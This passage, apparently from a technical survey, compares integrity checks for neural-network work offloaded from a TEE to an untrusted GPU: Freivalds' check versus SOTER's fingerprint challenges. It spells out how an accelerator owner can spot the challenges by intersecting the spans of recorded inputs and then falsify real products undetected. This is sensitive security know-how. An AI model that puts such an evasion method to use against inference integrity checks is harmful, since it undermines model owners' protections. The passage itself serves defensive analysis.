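Another option is to accept results that are close enough. *TAO* (2025) describes a system that verifies neural networks without a TEE and allows a different margin of error for each type of operation. It combines guaranteed limits on rounding error with tighter thresholds based on measured errors. If two parties disagree about a result, a dispute procedure traces the difference to a single operation. The GPU runs its usual software at its usual speed.

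A TEE could combine such a margin with Freivalds' check, but the check would lose its simple guarantee, because any error inside the margin would pass. The margin has to cover rounding in hundreds of outputs added together, so the owner could change a single output by more than its own rounding error without failing the check. Such a change would hardly affect the answer, but it might be large enough to show where the output goes after unmasking, and so reveal the secret order.

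### Checking products of masked weights

Freivalds' check works just as well when the accelerator holds masked weights. The TEE has two places to apply it:

- After unmasking, it can test the true product against Ws. Replacing the masks doesn't affect s or Ws, so the TEE can keep both. The test also catches mistakes in the unmasking.
- Before unmasking, it can test the returned product against W′s, where W′ is the masked matrix. It then has to compute W′s again whenever it changes the masks, which takes about 590,000 multiplications for a BERT-sized layer.

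In either case, the TEE should finish the test before it applies the nonlinear step, so that no wrong product affects anything the owner can see. This would stop the swapped-column experiment, because the TEE would reject (30, 10) and return nothing.

The developer's server can compute Ws in advance and send both s and Ws to the TEE over an encrypted channel. The TEE then never has to load the weights, which helps on phones with only a few megabytes of protected memory. For the BERT-sized layer, two checks require as much arithmetic in the TEE as removing a rank-2 mask.

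The masks must also work in whole-number arithmetic. Scaling a column by a secret number modulo p is exactly reversible, while multiplying and then dividing by a random decimal leaves a rounding error. ArrowCloak and LoRO, which add low-rank masks, would need versions in modular arithmetic or a margin of error.

The check is harder to use in systems that let the accelerator run several steps in a row. In TransLinkGuard, the accelerator runs a whole attention block and half of the feed-forward block before the TEE receives any result. To verify that result, the TEE would have to receive every intermediate product, check each one, and compute every nonlinear step itself. Freivalds' original test can check the products inside attention, which multiply activations by other activations, by comparing (QKᵀ)s with Q(Kᵀs). For 768 × 768 matrices, this takes 1.8 million multiplications and no preparation.

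### SOTER's hidden challenges

SOTER, which scales each weight matrix by a secret number, tests the accelerator with fingerprint challenges, which are inputs whose correct outputs the TEE already knows. According to Saini and colleagues, TSQP uses the same method.

Shen and colleagues rejected two simpler versions. With a fixed set of challenges, an attacker watching the traffic would recognize the repeated inputs, answer them correctly and alter everything else. New random challenges would prevent this, but the TEE would have to compute the correct answers itself, on a processor up to 30 times slower at linear operations.

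Their solution uses the fact that a linear operator F, such as a convolution or a matrix multiplication, treats a sum of inputs as the sum of their outputs:

1. Before the first inference, the TEE draws ten random inputs for each offloaded operator and computes their correct outputs. Shen and colleagues call these pairs cornerstone fingerprints.
2. Each time the TEE sends an activation to the GPU, it picks some of the ten and adds up their inputs in new random proportions. This gives a challenge that the GPU has not seen before.
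3. It adds up the stored outputs in the same proportions, which gives the correct answer without running the operator.
4. It sends the activation and the challenge together in random order and compares the GPU's answer to the challenge with its own.

For example, suppose a layer turns (1, 0) into (3, 5) and (0, 1) into (7, 2), and the TEE has stored both pairs. With the proportions 4 and 6, the challenge is (4, 6), and the TEE can compute the correct answer as 4 × (3, 5) + 6 × (7, 2) = (54, 32).

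If the answers differ, the TEE aborts, draws new scaling factors and masks the weights again. SOTER also keeps the first two operators of every network in the TEE because the attacker may know the network's input. If the first operator ran on the GPU, the attacker could recognise the real data and identify the other input as the challenge.

This method is valid only for linear operators, which hold nearly all of the weights. The published description also applies it to ReLU, on the ground that ReLU preserves positive scaling, but the method also requires the operator to preserve addition. ReLU turns 1 into 1 and −1 into 0, so the outputs sum to 1, but the inputs sum to 0, which ReLU leaves at 0. An honest GPU would fail such a challenge.

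In SOTER's tests on six networks, the checks took 9.6% to 11.8% of total running time. Shen and colleagues also made 10,000 random changes to the weights on the GPU. SOTER detected all of them, 99.9% within ten challenges, with no false alarms.

That test is easier than detecting a real attack. Changing the weights affects both the challenge and the activation, so the GPU usually gets both wrong. An attacker can instead compute both correctly and alter only one. If he can't tell them apart, he alters the real activation, and goes unnoticed, half the time. If he does this in each of ten transfers, he escapes once in 1,024 attempts, which also gives 99.9% detection. But a single well-placed error can be enough to change the model's answer.

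Shen and colleagues compare distances to support their claim that the attacker can't tell mixed challenges from normal inputs. Distances between mixed challenges have the same bell-shaped distribution as those for normal inputs, while fixed challenges produce a clearly different one. Mixed challenges could still differ from normal inputs in other ways. For instance, an activation straight from a ReLU contains many exact zeros, while a mixture of ten matrices of random numbers would contain almost none.

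### Recognising the challenges

Saini and colleagues showed that the attacker can identify the challenges exactly. All of them are combinations of the same ten stored inputs, so they lie in a space of ten dimensions, just as masks built from a stored set do. The attacker can't collect pure samples, as he could from TransLinkGuard by sending zeros, because SOTER always mixes the challenges with real activations. He compares two sets of observations instead:

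1. He records everything the TEE sends to one operator during slightly more than ten inferences, and calls this set A. He then records a separate set B in the same way.
2. He computes the span of each set, meaning all the vectors that he can build by adding multiples of its members. Both spans contain the ten-dimensional space of the challenges.
3. He finds the vectors that belong to both spans. The real activations in the two sets come from unrelated inputs, so what the spans share is the space of the challenges.
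4. From then on, he tests every vector that the TEE sends. If it lies in the shared space, it is a challenge, and he returns the correct result. If it doesn't, it is real data, and he can return whatever he likes.

The third step is a system of linear equations. If a₁, a₂ and so on are the vectors in set A, and b₁, b₂ and so on those in set B, the attacker looks for numbers γ and δ with

γ₁a₁ + γ₂a₂ + … = δ₁b₁ + δ₂b₂ + …

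Suppose, for example, that the only stored input is (1, 2, 3, 1). Set A contains (2, 4, 6, 2) and (1, 0, 2, 5), and set B contains (3, 6, 9, 3) and (4, 1, 0, 2). The only vectors that the attacker can build from A and also from B are multiples of (1, 2, 3, 1), such as (6, 12, 18, 6), which is three times the first vector of A and twice the first vector of B. If the TEE next sends (5, 10, 15, 5) and (2, 7, 1, 3), the attacker answers the first correctly and the second incorrectly.

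With ten stored inputs, the challenges look unrelated, whereas with one the attacker could have noticed that some vectors are multiples of one another. He can still find the challenges' common space by solving the same equations. Twelve inferences with one activation and one challenge each give 24 vectors per set. Each vector has thousands of entries, so two sets that small would have no common space by chance if their vectors were unrelated.

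Saini and colleagues tested the attack on a simulation of SOTER's protocol, not on the system itself. They drew the activations from a normal distribution and computed modulo the prime 2³¹ − 1. The attack always succeeded with ten inferences per set and always failed with fewer, because the smaller sets didn't span the whole challenge space.

The attacker can work out that the TEE stores ten inputs by recording inferences. The number of independent vectors grows by two with each of the first ten inferences, one for the activation and one for the challenge. After that, new challenges are combinations of old ones, and the number grows by only one.

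The simulation leaves out two features of a real network, but neither seems likely to stop the attack. First, real activations resemble one another more than random ones do, so the two sets might share a few directions besides the challenges. Most activations would still lie partly outside the shared space, and the attacker would recognise them as real data. Second, SOTER uses floating-point numbers, so the attacker would have to test whether a vector lies close to the shared space instead of exactly in it. SOTER also scales the activations by a second secret number, but this doesn't prevent the attack, because scaling a vector doesn't move it out of the space.

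The bypass doesn't reveal any weights by itself. It gives the owner back the freedom to return false products.

### Why the two methods differ

Freivalds' check keeps s and Ws inside the TEE, and the accelerator does only its normal work. The attacker learns only whether a false result passed, and false results almost never pass. Challenges, in contrast, must be sent to the accelerator, so the attacker can collect them and look for what they have in common.

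The difference also affects the overhead. The following figures are for a BERT-sized layer, a 768-token text, and a challenge that is as large as the activation and made from all ten stored inputs.

| | Two Freivalds' checks | One challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplications in the TEE | 2.4 million | 11.8 million |
| Extra multiplications on the accelerator | none | 453 million |
| Numbers the TEE stores for the layer | about 3,000 | 11.8 million |
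| Chance that one false result passes | below 1 in 1.1 trillion | 1 in 2 |
| Chance after the bypass | unchanged | certain |

A challenge with a single row of 768 numbers would take only about 15,000 multiplications. But an attacker who altered one row at random among 768 real rows and one challenge row would have only a 1 in 769 chance of altering the challenge.

Rounding affects challenges too, making a GPU's answer to a mixture of ten inputs differ slightly from the same mixture of the ten stored answers. SOTER's protocol treats any mismatch as tampering, but the program presumably ignores very small ones.

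### Repairing the challenges

In Saini and colleagues' simulation, the changes that failed to protect TransLinkGuard's masks also failed to protect the challenges. When the TEE mixed a random selection of the stored inputs, the attacker needed more observations but still succeeded. The attacker's work grew only in proportion to the number of stored inputs, and so did the TEE's.

If the TEE drew fresh random numbers for each challenge, the attacker would have nothing to collect, but the TEE would have to run the layer on each challenge to learn the correct answer. For a challenge as large as the activation, that multiplication is as large as the one the TEE offloaded. Fresh masks are too slow for TransLinkGuard for the same reason.

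The trusted server that Saini and colleagues propose for input masks could also supply single-use challenges. The TEE could generate each input from a short seed, so the server would have to send only the answer, which is about 2.4 MB per BERT-sized layer for each 768-token text, at four bytes per number. But the server would do as much arithmetic as the accelerator, so the developer might as well run the model on the server.

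Freivalds' check takes much less computation than the challenges, but to use it SOTER would have to convert its weights and activations to integers or accept a margin of error. The GPU would also have to return the product of every linear operator, whereas SOTER lets it run a convolution, a ReLU and another convolution before returning a result. The GPU could continue without waiting for the TEE, as long as the TEE checked every product and recomputed every ReLU before releasing the answer. The amount of data moved would be close to Slalom's.
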